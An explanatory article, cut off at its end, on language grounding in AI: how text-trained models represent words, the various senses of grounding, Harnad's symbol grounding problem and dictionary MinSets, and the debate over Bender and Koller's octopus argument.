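# Language grounding in machine learning: how a model's words are tied to perception, action and the world

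## What does it mean for a language model's words to be grounded?

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of language, grounding is whatever connects a word to something beyond other words. Someone who knows the word "mug" can talk about mugs, knows what one looks and feels like, and can hand one over when asked. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns the word largely from text. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether the model's word "mug" has any connection to actual mugs, partly because they use "grounding" to mean several different things.

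### How a text model represents words

A language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its basic task is to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers derive the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, from a large body of text before training, and according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it does not change after that. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) mentions a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Common words usually get a token each, while rarer ones are split into pieces. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows a sentence in which "Leiden" is split into "Lei" and "den" while "beautiful" stays whole.

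The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. These numbers are useful because of what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguist J. R. Firth put the idea this way in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so a program that tracks only neighbouring words can place the two close together without a definition of either.

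Early systems did this by counting. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, the row of counts for "cherry" might have 442 in the column for "pie" and 2 in the column for "computer", and the row for "strawberry" shows a similar pattern. The usual measure of closeness between two such rows, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

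The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths, so a common word and a rare one can still match. For example, suppose the counts for the context words "coffee" and "engine" are (80, 2) for "mug", (60, 3) for "cup" and (1, 70) for "piston". The cosine is just under 1 for "mug" and "cup", and about 0.04 for "mug" and "piston".

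Modern models learn their vectors by prediction instead of counting, and they compute a new vector for a word each time it appears in a different context. The older method word2vec gave each word a single vector, which worked badly for words with more than one meaning, such as "mug" (a cup, or to rob someone). In a current model, "mug" has a different vector after "she filled her" than after "a thief tried to".

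During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure measures the error in this prediction as the surprisal of the token that actually follows, −log P(token | preceding tokens). For example, if the text is "she poured the coffee into her mug" and the model gave "mug" a probability of 0.2, the surprisal is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms); at 0.02, it would be 3.9. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable in that context, and it does this over an enormous amount of text. To write, the model samples a token from its predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

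Developers call this stage pre-training. In later stages, called fine-tuning, they adjust the same parameters towards other goals. In one common method, people judge the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. The change of goal matters for grounding because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023; final version 2026) point out in their philosophical paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, fine-tuning can introduce standards such as factual accuracy, and whether an answer is accurate depends on facts outside the text.

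Still, a text-only model, one that trains on no images, sound or actions, never meets a mug. Its vector for "mug" lies near its vector for "cup" because writers use the two words alike. The writers did handle mugs, and what they wrote reflects that, so the text carries some information about mugs at second hand. (Many systems that go by the name "large language model" now take in images as well, which changes what they have to work with.)

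### Three senses of grounding

Referential grounding concerns what a word is about, which is called its referent. "Mug" is about mugs, including mugs that nobody in the conversation has seen, and "the mug by the sink" is about one in particular. Coelho Mollo and Millière define this kind of grounding as whatever connects a representation to things in the world. They count maps and internal states as representations along with words, so the word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both about the same city. For a model, the issue is whether the vector for "mug" is itself about mugs or whether human readers supply that connection. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the same worry about earlier AI systems in 1990, calling it the symbol grounding problem.

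Perceptual grounding links a word to sensory or bodily information. The word "mug", for example, is linked to the outline of a mug with its handle, its weight and the warmth felt through its side. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students for the meaning of "red". One student usually answers that red is a colour, which only names its category. Others mention wavelengths of light or the hexadecimal codes that computers use. Children can pick out red things without knowing any of this, because they learned the word from seeing red things.

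Many authors prefer the term "sensorimotor grounding" because words can be tied to movement as well as perception. In an example from Coelho Mollo and Millière, "football" is tied to the movements of kicking and the sight of the pitch. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the term: a connection between words and sensory representations within one system, and direct contact between a system's sensors and the world. A model that learned from a stored archive of mug photographs would have the internal connection but arguably not the direct contact.

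Interactive grounding comes from acting and finding out what happened. For example, a robot asked for a mug might bring a bowl and see the person shake her head. In *Symbol, Conversational, and Societal Grounding with a Toy Robot*, Kennington and Plane (2017) proposed a similar game for Cozmo, a toy robot with a small camera, in which a person names an object and the robot has to find it. Each word gets its own classifier, a small program that scores how well an object fits the word, and they planned to use the person's facial expressions as approval or disapproval. In early results, with very little training data, the classifiers selected the correct object about half of the time. The camera was one obstacle. It was black-and-white, so the robot could not have told a red mug from a blue one by colour, and it could see only one or two objects at once. Words like "left" were another, because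 their meaning depends on where the speaker is standing.

The action can also take place in software. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that an AI agent gets feedback on its use of the word "delete" when it deletes a file and then cannot open it. They add that this feedback reaches the model mostly as more text.

Communicative grounding is a form of interactive grounding in which the feedback comes from a conversation partner. It is the process by which partners establish that they have understood each other, and the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave an influential account of it in 1991. For example, if someone asks for "the mug" when there are three on the table, their partner can ask "which one?" to establish which mug they mean.

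In ordinary life, these kinds of grounding tend to occur together. Kennington and Plane imagine a child holding a pine cone while an adult says "that's a pine cone". The child connects the words with what she sees and feels. She and the adult now also share the knowledge that she has heard the name. The adult could name the object only because English speakers already agree on what "pine cone" denotes, which Kennington and Plane call societal grounding. A machine can have any one of these kinds of grounding without the others, so researchers have had to name them separately.

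### Relational and source grounding, and a five-way classification

Two other uses of the term involve neither perception nor action. In relational grounding, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. For example, someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried males learns something about "bachelor" from the words "unmarried" and "male". Training on text gives a model a great deal of relational grounding, because its vectors record how words are used with one another.

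Source grounding ties an answer to documents or stored data. A shop's chatbot is grounded in this sense when it looks up a mug in the catalogue and reports its price. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this epistemic grounding and give the older example of MYCIN, a 1970s program that searched a stock of medical facts and rules to diagnose blood infections. They note that a language model might also work as a kind of knowledge base without any look-up, because it can reproduce so many facts from its parameters.

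Their paper sorts the whole field into five notions, which line up with the referential, perceptual and interactive senses as follows.

| Coelho Mollo and Millière's term | What it connects | The case of "mug" | Nearest of the three senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and its referent | The mugs that the word is about | Referential |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | The look, weight and warmth of a mug | Perceptual |
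| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Settling which mug the guest wants | Interactive, where a partner is involved |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Mug" beside "cup" and "handle" | None; it stays within language |
| Epistemic | A word and stored knowledge | The catalogue entry for a mug | None; this is source grounding |

The classification has no row for learning from the results of one's own actions, as the robot might after bringing the bowl. Some of this learning belongs under sensorimotor grounding, which includes movement, but correcting a failed action differs from storing a representation of reaching. The purpose of the classification explains the gap. Someone building a household robot would have good reason to divide grounding differently, but Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know which kind could give a model's internal states a meaning that does not depend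 on human interpreters. Their answer is referential grounding, because each of the other kinds ties one representation to another and leaves open how any of them reaches the world. They go on to argue that text-trained models can achieve referential grounding.

### What engineers and cognitive scientists mean by the word

Engineers have used the term more loosely than this classification suggests. In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) surveyed natural language processing (NLP) papers from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned grounding in the title or abstract. They found that NLP researchers apply the word to "any linking of text to data or non-textual modality", including images, video, knowledge bases, tables, computer programs and signals of brain activity.

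Cognitive scientists use "grounding" more narrowly than engineers do, to mean the process of establishing what information two people must share to communicate successfully. A program that matches captions to photographs is grounded in the engineers' sense, but it has not begun the process cognitive scientists describe.

The survey also found that the number of new datasets grew, especially for images, with no similar rise for conversation or for robots and other agents that interact with people. Work in more than one language was very rare. These trends are little evidence about the field today, because the survey covers work only up to 2020, before ChatGPT, and its keyword search misses research on grounding that doesn't use the word. The finding about terminology is less dated. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, published six years after the survey period ends, still introduces the different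 notions of grounding as often conflated.

Chandu and colleagues describe two ways an exchange can run. In static grounding, a person asks a question, such as a request for the weather report, and the program queries its data and answers. Everyone assumes the database is accurate, so success depends only on whether the program links the question to the right entry. In dynamic grounding, the program first requests a clarification or acknowledges what it has heard, and the person clarifies or confirms. They repeat this until they have common ground, and then the program queries its data and answers.

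When a user says "Bring me my mug," a dynamic system can use the loop to ask which mug is theirs. A static system has to rely on a record of who owns which mug, and if the record is out of date, it will bring the wrong one and count the task as a success.

Chandu and colleagues divide the process of reaching common ground into four stages. First, the program has to locate the thing, which for "blue sweater" means handling "blue", "sweater" and the combination. Second, it has to check the result against stored knowledge. Third, it has to use common sense to infer, for example, that a person who feels cold and asks for a blue coat wants something like a warm sweater coat, not a formal one. The fourth stage is personal, because partners who talk often develop shortcuts. Two housemates might go on calling a mug "the blue one" long after its glaze has faded to grey. Chandu and colleagues accept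 such departures from the literal truth as long as both parties agree on them and the communication works.

### How the senses come apart

The faded mug shows that a word can be well grounded in one sense and poorly in another. People can refer to things they have never perceived. Nobody has seen or touched a quark, one of the particles that make up protons and neutrons, yet people refer to quarks without difficulty. In their 2026 blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which has the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that we learn about quarks through testimony, diagrams, instruments and books.

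That helps the case for text-trained models less than it may seem. A physics student who reads about quarks has also spent years seeing and handling other things, including the instruments, while a text-only model has only the reading. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that this complete dependence on human intermediaries differs substantially from the biological case.

Suppose a kitchen camera is connected to a system that labels objects, and the system has correctly labeled mugs thousands of times. When a guest asks for "my mug", it indicates the nearest one. The system reliably links images to a word, but it has done nothing to find out which mug the guest meant. Whether its word refers to mugs at all is also open to dispute, since Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model with pixels as input still needs the right learning history before its states represent anything more than patterns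 of pixels. Perception doesn't guarantee mutual understanding between people either, since two people with good eyesight can each say "my mug" and have different mugs in mind.

Words can also be grounded in a source without being grounded in the other ways. A weather program can reproduce its database entries exactly and still give the user false information if the database is wrong.

### Grounded content, understanding and consciousness

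We can make three separate claims about a model: that some state inside it is about mugs, that it understands the sentence "the mug is chipped", and that it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue only for the first kind of claim, which concerns content, and say explicitly that it does not entail the other two. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges in a scene. On the theories of representation that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, the activity of those neurons represents edges, even though none of the neurons understands the word "edge".

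The evidence for understanding also differs from the evidence for consciousness. For understanding, van Duijn and colleagues can draw on many behavioural tests, including altered versions of familiar tasks that reveal when a model relies on memorised patterns. For consciousness, they find no agreed measure of what to look for inside a model, and a model's reports about its own experience generally count as weak evidence.

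Some philosophers doubt that grounding can be separated from experience. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that grounding is something organisms achieve by encountering the world. A child who learns the word "cat" has already met cats, and the word attaches to those experiences. If that is right, a system that experiences nothing has nothing to attach its words to, however well it writes. But this makes experience a precondition of grounding, a thesis that needs an argument and that Coelho Mollo and Millière reject. Even if Cojocariu is right, proving that a system has experiences would not settle which of its words are about cats.

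## What is the symbol grounding problem?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in an AI program that follows hand-written rules can mean something to the program itself, and not only to the people who interpret them.

### Programs whose meanings come from the programmer

The standard example of such a program is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It controlled a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls, and a user could type an instruction such as "Pick up a big red block". According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Winograd wrote parsing rules to work out the grammar of a sentence, inference rules to derive facts that the user had not stated (such as where a block was after a move), and action rules to change the simulated world. He also added axioms, including one that ruled out any reading of a sentence that would put two blocks in the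 same place.

SHRDLU used "block" correctly, and the word was connected to simulated blocks, not only to other words. But Winograd had made that connection himself. He chose which records in the computer's memory went with the symbol "block" and decided that those records would stand for blocks. If he had shown users "crate" wherever the program had "block", the program would have gone through the same steps, and people would have taken it for a simulation of a warehouse.

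Harnad calls a program like this a symbol system. Its symbols are arbitrary tokens. The word "block", for example, looks nothing like a block. Explicit rules combine the tokens into longer strings based only on the tokens' shapes. People can also give the whole system a consistent interpretation. A thermostat doesn't qualify because, although it acts as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it contains no statement of that rule.

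At the time, many cognitive scientists thought that the mind was a symbol system too. Harnad objected that the meanings in a symbol system are "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meanings of the words in a book. If so, treating the mind as a symbol system can't explain how the meanings got into our heads.

Stevan Harnad took his first illustration of the problem from the philosopher John Searle, who published the Chinese Room argument in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing by hand everything that a Chinese-speaking computer program does. He receives Chinese characters, follows rules for manipulating them by their shape, and sends back replies that a Chinese speaker would find normal, but he understands none of it. Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either, because it does nothing that he isn't doing.

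Harnad treats the Chinese Room as a case of the symbol grounding problem, but Coelho Mollo and Millière separate the two. Searle asks whether the computer understands, while Harnad asks how its symbols could be meaningful, whether or not it understands anything. Searle directs his argument at neural networks as well as rule-based programs, and uses it to cast doubt on real machine intelligence in general, whereas Harnad thinks the grounding problem has a solution.

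### The dictionary argument

Harnad illustrates the problem with a person who has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. She looks up a word and finds a string of characters she doesn't know. She looks up the first of those and finds more. The dictionary is finite, so she eventually comes back to characters she has already looked up, in what Harnad calls a merry-go-round, still without knowing what any of them means.

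This version is difficult but perhaps not impossible, since cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient languages. But they already had a first language and knew a lot about the world, so they could guess, for example, what an ancient culture was likely to write about. In Harnad's second version, the learner has no such help and must acquire Chinese as a first language, again from the dictionary alone.

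A definition explains a word only to someone who already knows the words in the definition. A learner who starts with no meanings therefore can't learn any from definitions alone. People do know what their words mean, so they must have learned some of them in another way.

As an argument about definitions, this is hard to fault. In a footnote, Harnad extends it to the whole of Chinese literature, which he says would leave the task "just as impossible". That is a much larger claim, because a literature shows how people use words in countless situations as well as how they define them, and the footnote offers no separate argument for it. (Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later argued for something similar with a story about an octopus that intercepts telegraph messages.)

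Defenders of the symbolic approach, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that this treats most of the problem as a detail. To connect "horse" to horses, a system has to distinguish horses from everything else it might encounter, and plugging in a camera doesn't explain how it could do that.

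### Harnad's solution

Harnad begins with two human abilities, which he calls discrimination and identification. People discriminate when they tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. They identify when they call an animal a horse rather than a mule or a donkey.

He proposes that discrimination relies on iconic representations, which are internal copies of the pattern an object produces on the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. To judge whether two horses look the same, the system in effect lays one copy over the other and registers how much they differ.

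Icons alone aren't enough to identify a horse, because horses can produce endlessly many shapes, which blend into those of mules and donkeys. The system also needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. Some of these representations may be innate, but the system has to learn most of them from experience. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn them by receiving icons along with feedback about their correct names, and adjusting its connections until it named them correctly.

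At this stage, "horse" is only a label that the system produces when a horse is present. Harnad denies that it yet means "this is a horse", because the system can't combine the label with others to state anything. The last step adds combination:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

A system that has learned to recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one, if it has been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad thinks that, given enough grounded names and some logical words such as "not" and "all", descriptions could supply the rest of the language. He says that some set of words must be grounded directly, but not that "horse" must be one of them.

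Unlike SHRDLU's labels, this system's labels are not interchangeable. If someone swapped its symbols for "horse" and "stone", it would call the next horse a stone.

### How many words must a learner already know?

Harnad's research group in Montreal later turned the question of the base vocabulary into a mathematical problem. Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, treat a dictionary as a directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from each defining word to the word that it helps define. Suppose that a learner already knows a set of words *U*. After one round of looking things up, she knows

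R(*U*) = *U* ∪ {every word whose definition uses only words in *U*}

She repeats this until a round adds nothing new. If she then knows the whole dictionary, *U* is a grounding set. A minimal grounding set, or MinSet, is a grounding set with the fewest possible words.

Here is a dictionary of six words, ignoring grammatical words such as "not", "what" and "do":

| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
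|---|---|---|
| good | not bad | bad |
| bad | not good | good |
| food | what you eat | eat |
| eat | what you do with food | food |
| treat | good food | good, food |
| feast | to eat treats | eat, treat |

A learner who knows only "good" can work out "bad" but then gets stuck, because "food" and "eat" each require the other. If she knows "good" and "food", she can work out "bad", "eat" and "treat" in the first round and "feast" in the second. The MinSet therefore has two words. It isn't unique, since {good, eat}, {bad, food} and {bad, eat} work equally well.

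In each case, the learner has one word from each circle of definitions. Blondin Massé and colleagues prove that, in general, a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle. If the set misses a circle, she can't learn a first word in that circle, because she would already need to know the word before it. If the set misses no circle, she can start from any unknown word and move back through the unknown words in the definitions without ever returning to one she has visited. She must therefore reach a word whose definition she fully understands. She learns that word, and the same reasoning applies to the rest.

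We can narrow the search for a MinSet by repeatedly deleting words that appear in no remaining definition, which doesn't affect the answer. "Feast" appears in no definition, so we can delete it first, and then "treat" for the same reason. The words left when we can delete no more are called the kernel, and here they are "good", "bad", "food" and "eat". Finding the smallest grounding set inside the kernel is much harder. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves it efficiently for every graph.

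In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues applied the method to four English dictionaries, two of them for learners.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | MinSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computation produced only a near-optimal answer, so the true minimum may be a little lower. In all four dictionaries, a MinSet contains at most about 1.5% of the words. Both learner's dictionaries were supposed to define everything with a controlled vocabulary of 2,000 words. The researchers found that the definitions often used words outside it, but also that fewer than 500 well-chosen words would have been enough.

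These numbers depend on large simplifications. The researchers kept only the first meaning of each word and treated each definition as an unordered collection of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding* (2025) explains that using first meanings avoided having to work out which sense a definition intends. This can badly misrepresent a definition. Blondin Massé and colleagues themselves cite a definition of "dominant" as "the fifth note of a musical scale of eight notes", where "note" and "scale" do not have their most common meanings. They also note that real readers can often follow a definition without knowing every word in it, which the model does not allow.

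Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, warns against reading a MinSet as a list of the words a child has to learn first, because lexicographers write dictionaries for adults and because children need far more direct experience than the formal minimum.

The results also only partly support the idea that the base words are the ones closest to the senses. Most of the kernel is a large core of words that all lead to one another through definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that people learn these core words earlier and use them more often than the rest of the dictionary, but that the core words are no more concrete. The more concrete words are in small clusters around the core, and every MinSet includes words from both the core and the clusters. The differences were modest, and many rare words had no concreteness ratings.

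More basically, a graph can't explain how anyone learns the base words. The mathematics shows that a learner needs some information from outside the dictionary, but the researchers only assume that it comes through the senses.

### Harnad's view of language models

In 1990, Harnad wrote that neural networks escape the symbol grounding problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. However, the networks he proposed would learn from sensory patterns, while a text-only language model receives tokens, which are as arbitrary as SHRDLU's symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the language-model version of the problem the vector grounding problem, since replacing symbols with vectors doesn't by itself connect the vectors to anything in the world.

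Harnad argues that language models are completely ungrounded. He explains why in *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4 that was also published in a journal in 2025. He distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, T2 and T3. To pass T2, a machine must converse in text so well that nobody can distinguish it from a normal person over a lifetime, not just in a twenty-minute contest. To pass T3, it must also be a robot that can do what people do with the things they talk about.

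Searle's Chinese Room argument is one reason Harnad thinks T2 isn't enough. Any computer can run a given program, and in principle so can Searle, so he could produce the right Chinese replies without understanding them. He couldn't become a T3 robot by following its program, because seeing and grasping things takes more than computation, so the argument doesn't count against T3. It doesn't show that a T3 robot would understand, though, and Harnad holds that understanding also feels like something, which no behavioural test can establish.

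Another reason is a new form of the dictionary argument. Suppose a castaway's only food is mushrooms, some of which are toxic. She can learn which are safe by trial and error, which Harnad calls direct grounding. Or someone who already knows could tell her that the safe ones have grey stems, which he calls indirect grounding. But the advice helps only if she already knows what "grey" and "stem" refer to. A text-only model has no directly grounded words, so on this view descriptions cannot ground any others for it.

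A textbook can teach the castaway about mushrooms even though its words are not grounded for the textbook itself, and so can a chatbot. Harnad can therefore accept that models are useful, even as teachers, without accepting that they mean anything by what they write.

Action matters much more in this account than it did in 1990, when Harnad set motor skills aside. Trial and error requires a learner who can act and make mistakes, though not one who has every sense. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, but touch and movement gave her enough directly grounded words to learn the rest through language.

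Harnad also denies that engineers can ground a finished language model by adding a camera, wheels and arms. He thinks grounding has to start from the senses and work upwards, category by category, and that attaching names to a few objects afterwards would give only a "toy" capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagreed when they discussed it. He thought that models have "another kind" of understanding, and that the methods behind them would extend to sensing and eventually to movement.

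Harnad's earlier standard supports Bengio's position. In 1990, Harnad proposed judging a system by whether it could discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A robot that began as a language model would pass if it learned to do all of that, whatever order it had learned things in. Harnad can still doubt, as a prediction about engineering, that anyone will succeed this way.

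### Why do ungrounded models do so well?

Harnad admits that the models' abilities surprised him. His 1990 paper had suggested that programs without grounding would keep making absurd mistakes that exposed the lack, such as not knowing that a phone stays where it is after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He thought then that programmers could not fix this no matter how many facts they added. Language models handle such questions easily, so he now needs another explanation for their success.

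He proposes that language has "benign biases", regularities that become detectable only in enormous amounts of text and that steer a model towards sensible output. The most basic is that people with grounded words wrote the text. Harnad adds several more speculative ones:

- **Resemblance at scale.** The sentence "the cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat. Across billions of sentences, however, the pattern of what people say and don't say may come to resemble what they are talking about.
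- **Category learning.** When people learn a difficult category, such as cancerous cells, its members come to look slightly more alike to them and non-members slightly more different. Neural networks show a similar effect in their internal representations, and Harnad wonders whether it also happens when a model learns categories from descriptions.
- **Mirroring.** Speaking and understanding are closely linked abilities in people, and this may keep what people write consistent with what others will understand.
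- **Limits on thought.** The linguist Noam Chomsky has suggested that some grammatical rules are universal because sentences that break them are unthinkable. If so, all human text already obeys the laws of thought.

He also lists the small size of MinSets, but explains little about how this would help a model. He calls the proposals hunches and offers little evidence for them, apart from the category effect in neural networks. He thinks they only narrow down what a model is likely to write, and do not connect its words to anything but other words. The first hunch makes it harder for him to maintain that a model lacks grounding "completely, not partially", because if patterns in text do resemble the world, a model that learns them has learned something about the world.

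*Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* is Harnad's most recent and blunter statement, a reply to Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who claim that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem. Harnad writes that the models are "cheating" on T2 and compares their training text to a "superhuman database of crib notes". The comparison explains where the models' answers come from, but it doesn't settle whether a model trained on so much text has learned what the text is about.

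### Does a link to the senses reach the world?

Harnad's solution is a form of sensorimotor grounding, so it faces the objection from Coelho Mollo and Millière that such grounding only ties one representation to another. If a system connects the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse, we still need to explain what makes the image about horses. If the answer is that the image resembles a horse, we need to explain how resemblance produces meaning. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several other authors think the grounding problem applies to more than symbols.

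Harnad had already conceded part of this in his 1990 paper, where he wrote that an iconic representation no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. He argued that the icon doesn't need to mean anything. Its connection to the horse is "purely causal", because the horse affects the senses and a history of dealing with horses has changed how the system responds. In his view, the meaning belongs to the whole system, once it can both combine its symbols and apply them correctly to the things they refer to.

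This stops the regress, because the chain of causes ends at a horse and not at another representation. But it leaves open why the word "horse" is about the animal and not about another link in the chain. The horse reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern triggers the feature detector. The retinal pattern precedes the word just as reliably as the animal does.

Harnad's best available answer comes from his later emphasis on action. When the castaway eats a toxic mushroom, the mushroom makes her ill, not the pattern on her retina. If a toxic kind looks just like a safe one, she has to tell them apart by some other feature, perhaps smell. She learns of her mistakes from the effects of the mushrooms themselves, so we have a reason to say that her category is about mushrooms and not about how they look.

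Harnad also borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people have learned the word "gold" entirely from samples of fool's gold. Harnad says that "gold" would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out, and that they could later have found better features for recognising it. The features that speakers currently rely on therefore can't determine what the word refers to.

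But if a word gets its referent through correction by the world, the senses matter mainly because that correction usually comes through them. Harnad would need a further argument that it can't come any other way. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, think a text-trained model's states can refer through their causal history.

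## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding, 2020) that meaning can't be learned from text alone. Their argument applies directly to language models because their learner can have any amount of ordinary text, whereas Harnad's dictionary learner had only definitions.

### Bender and Koller's argument

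The slides of their talk, included in the University of Washington's *Neural language models* lecture, define *form* as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, pixels or bytes, or movements of the tongue and lips. They define *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language, treated as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the speaker's communicative intent. For example, a guest who says "my mug is empty" may intend to ask for more coffee.

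The sentence also has a standing meaning that stays the same across contexts: the speaker's mug has nothing in it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces this distinction between speaker meaning and linguistic meaning to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice. For Bender and Koller, *understanding* an expression means recovering the speaker's intent from it and its context.

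With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. The training data of a text-only model consists entirely of form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and communicative intents, which lie outside language.
3. A learner who observes only form can't learn how form relates to anything outside it.
4. Therefore, a text-only model can't learn meaning, and so it can't understand language.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and premise 2 is a definition that some philosophers reject. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which resembles the claim that nobody can fill in the right-hand column of a phrase book by studying the left-hand column, however long the book is.

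Bender and Koller support it with two thought experiments. In the first, two people live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding patterns. One day it takes the place of one islander and starts answering the other.

At first this goes well. If the islander mentions a pretty sunset, the octopus can compare it to lava lamps. If she describes a catapult she has made for coconuts, it can reply, "Cool idea! Great job!" Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only a stick, and asks what to do. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller gave her plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and one of its replies was "You're not going to get away with this!" They conclude that the octopus's earlier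 replies made sense only because the islander actively interpreted them.

In the second thought experiment, the learner studies all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It sees the text of the programs but never what they do when they run. It is then asked to give the output of a program, possibly one from the training data. Bender and Koller agree that this test is unfair, because nothing in the data tells the learner what the computer is supposed to do with the code. They think a model trained only on text is in the same position with English.

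### The prediction about new questions

The octopus story combines a claim of principle, that no amount of form is enough to learn meaning, with a prediction, that new practical questions will expose a system that hasn't learned it.

The prediction has not held up well, since current chatbots give usable advice on fending off a bear with a stick. Bender and Koller also predicted that a model trained only on text could not learn arithmetic. Guerzhoy (2024) counts this as a failed prediction in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, citing small language models that learned to add integers. Current models do much harder mathematics.

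One defence of Bender and Koller is that many current chatbots also train on images and human feedback, so their success doesn't show what text can do by itself. However, text-only models were already giving sensible practical advice before developers added images. The other defence is that the octopus heard only two people chatting, while a language model's training text includes survival guides and many stories about bears. The octopus might well fail where the model succeeds, but it would fail because it had too little text, so the story would no longer support a claim about text in general.

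This makes the claim of principle harder to support with examples, though it does not refute it. If models answer well because they have learned some meaning, premise 3 is false. If they have learned none, a system can give good advice about bears without having learned meaning, and bad advice is no longer a reliable sign that meaning is missing.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject premise 2. They read Bender and Koller as assuming that a word gets its meaning from its referent, and they point out that many meaningful words, such as "justice", have no obvious referent. People can also think about an aphid-sized accordion, which doesn't exist, and a perpetual motion machine, which couldn't.

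Piantadosi and Hill think that even ordinary objects get their most important properties from their relations to other concepts. A typical postage stamp is a small piece of paper, but we can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that exist only online. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, yet we recognise each of them as a stamp. They suggest this is because a stamp is, very roughly, something people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The concept is therefore tied to payment, letters and delivery, and changes when one of those concepts changes. For example, once credit cards existed, everyone knew that stamps could be bought with them.

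Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. Another example is the equation *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without fully defining any of them. Most people can say little about what forces ultimately are, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning.

On this view, a model has part of the meaning of "stamp" if it has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered. The octopus likewise has part of the meaning of "coconut", but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can tell whether a model has meaning only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not by looking at its training data. Later experiments examine these relations.

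The examples show that some words don't need a referent, but not that all words can do without one. We can reason about the "king of San Francisco", although there isn't one, partly because "San Francisco" refers to a city. Someone who knows about aphids and accordions can imagine an aphid-sized accordion. Piantadosi and Hill accept some of this, treating reference as one optional part of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not for others.

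Bender and Koller also define meaning by intent rather than reference, so they could accept the argument about stamps and still object that a model intends nothing. Piantadosi and Hill reply that a model's sentences come from structured internal states that have conceptual roles, which gives the sentences a kind of intended meaning. They also think it probable that large models do some implicit planning about what a sentence will achieve, though this was mostly conjecture in 2022.

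### Traces of the world in text

A different reply accepts that meaning involves the world but denies premise 3. People usually try to write things that are true, relevant and new to the reader, so the facts influence which sentences they write.

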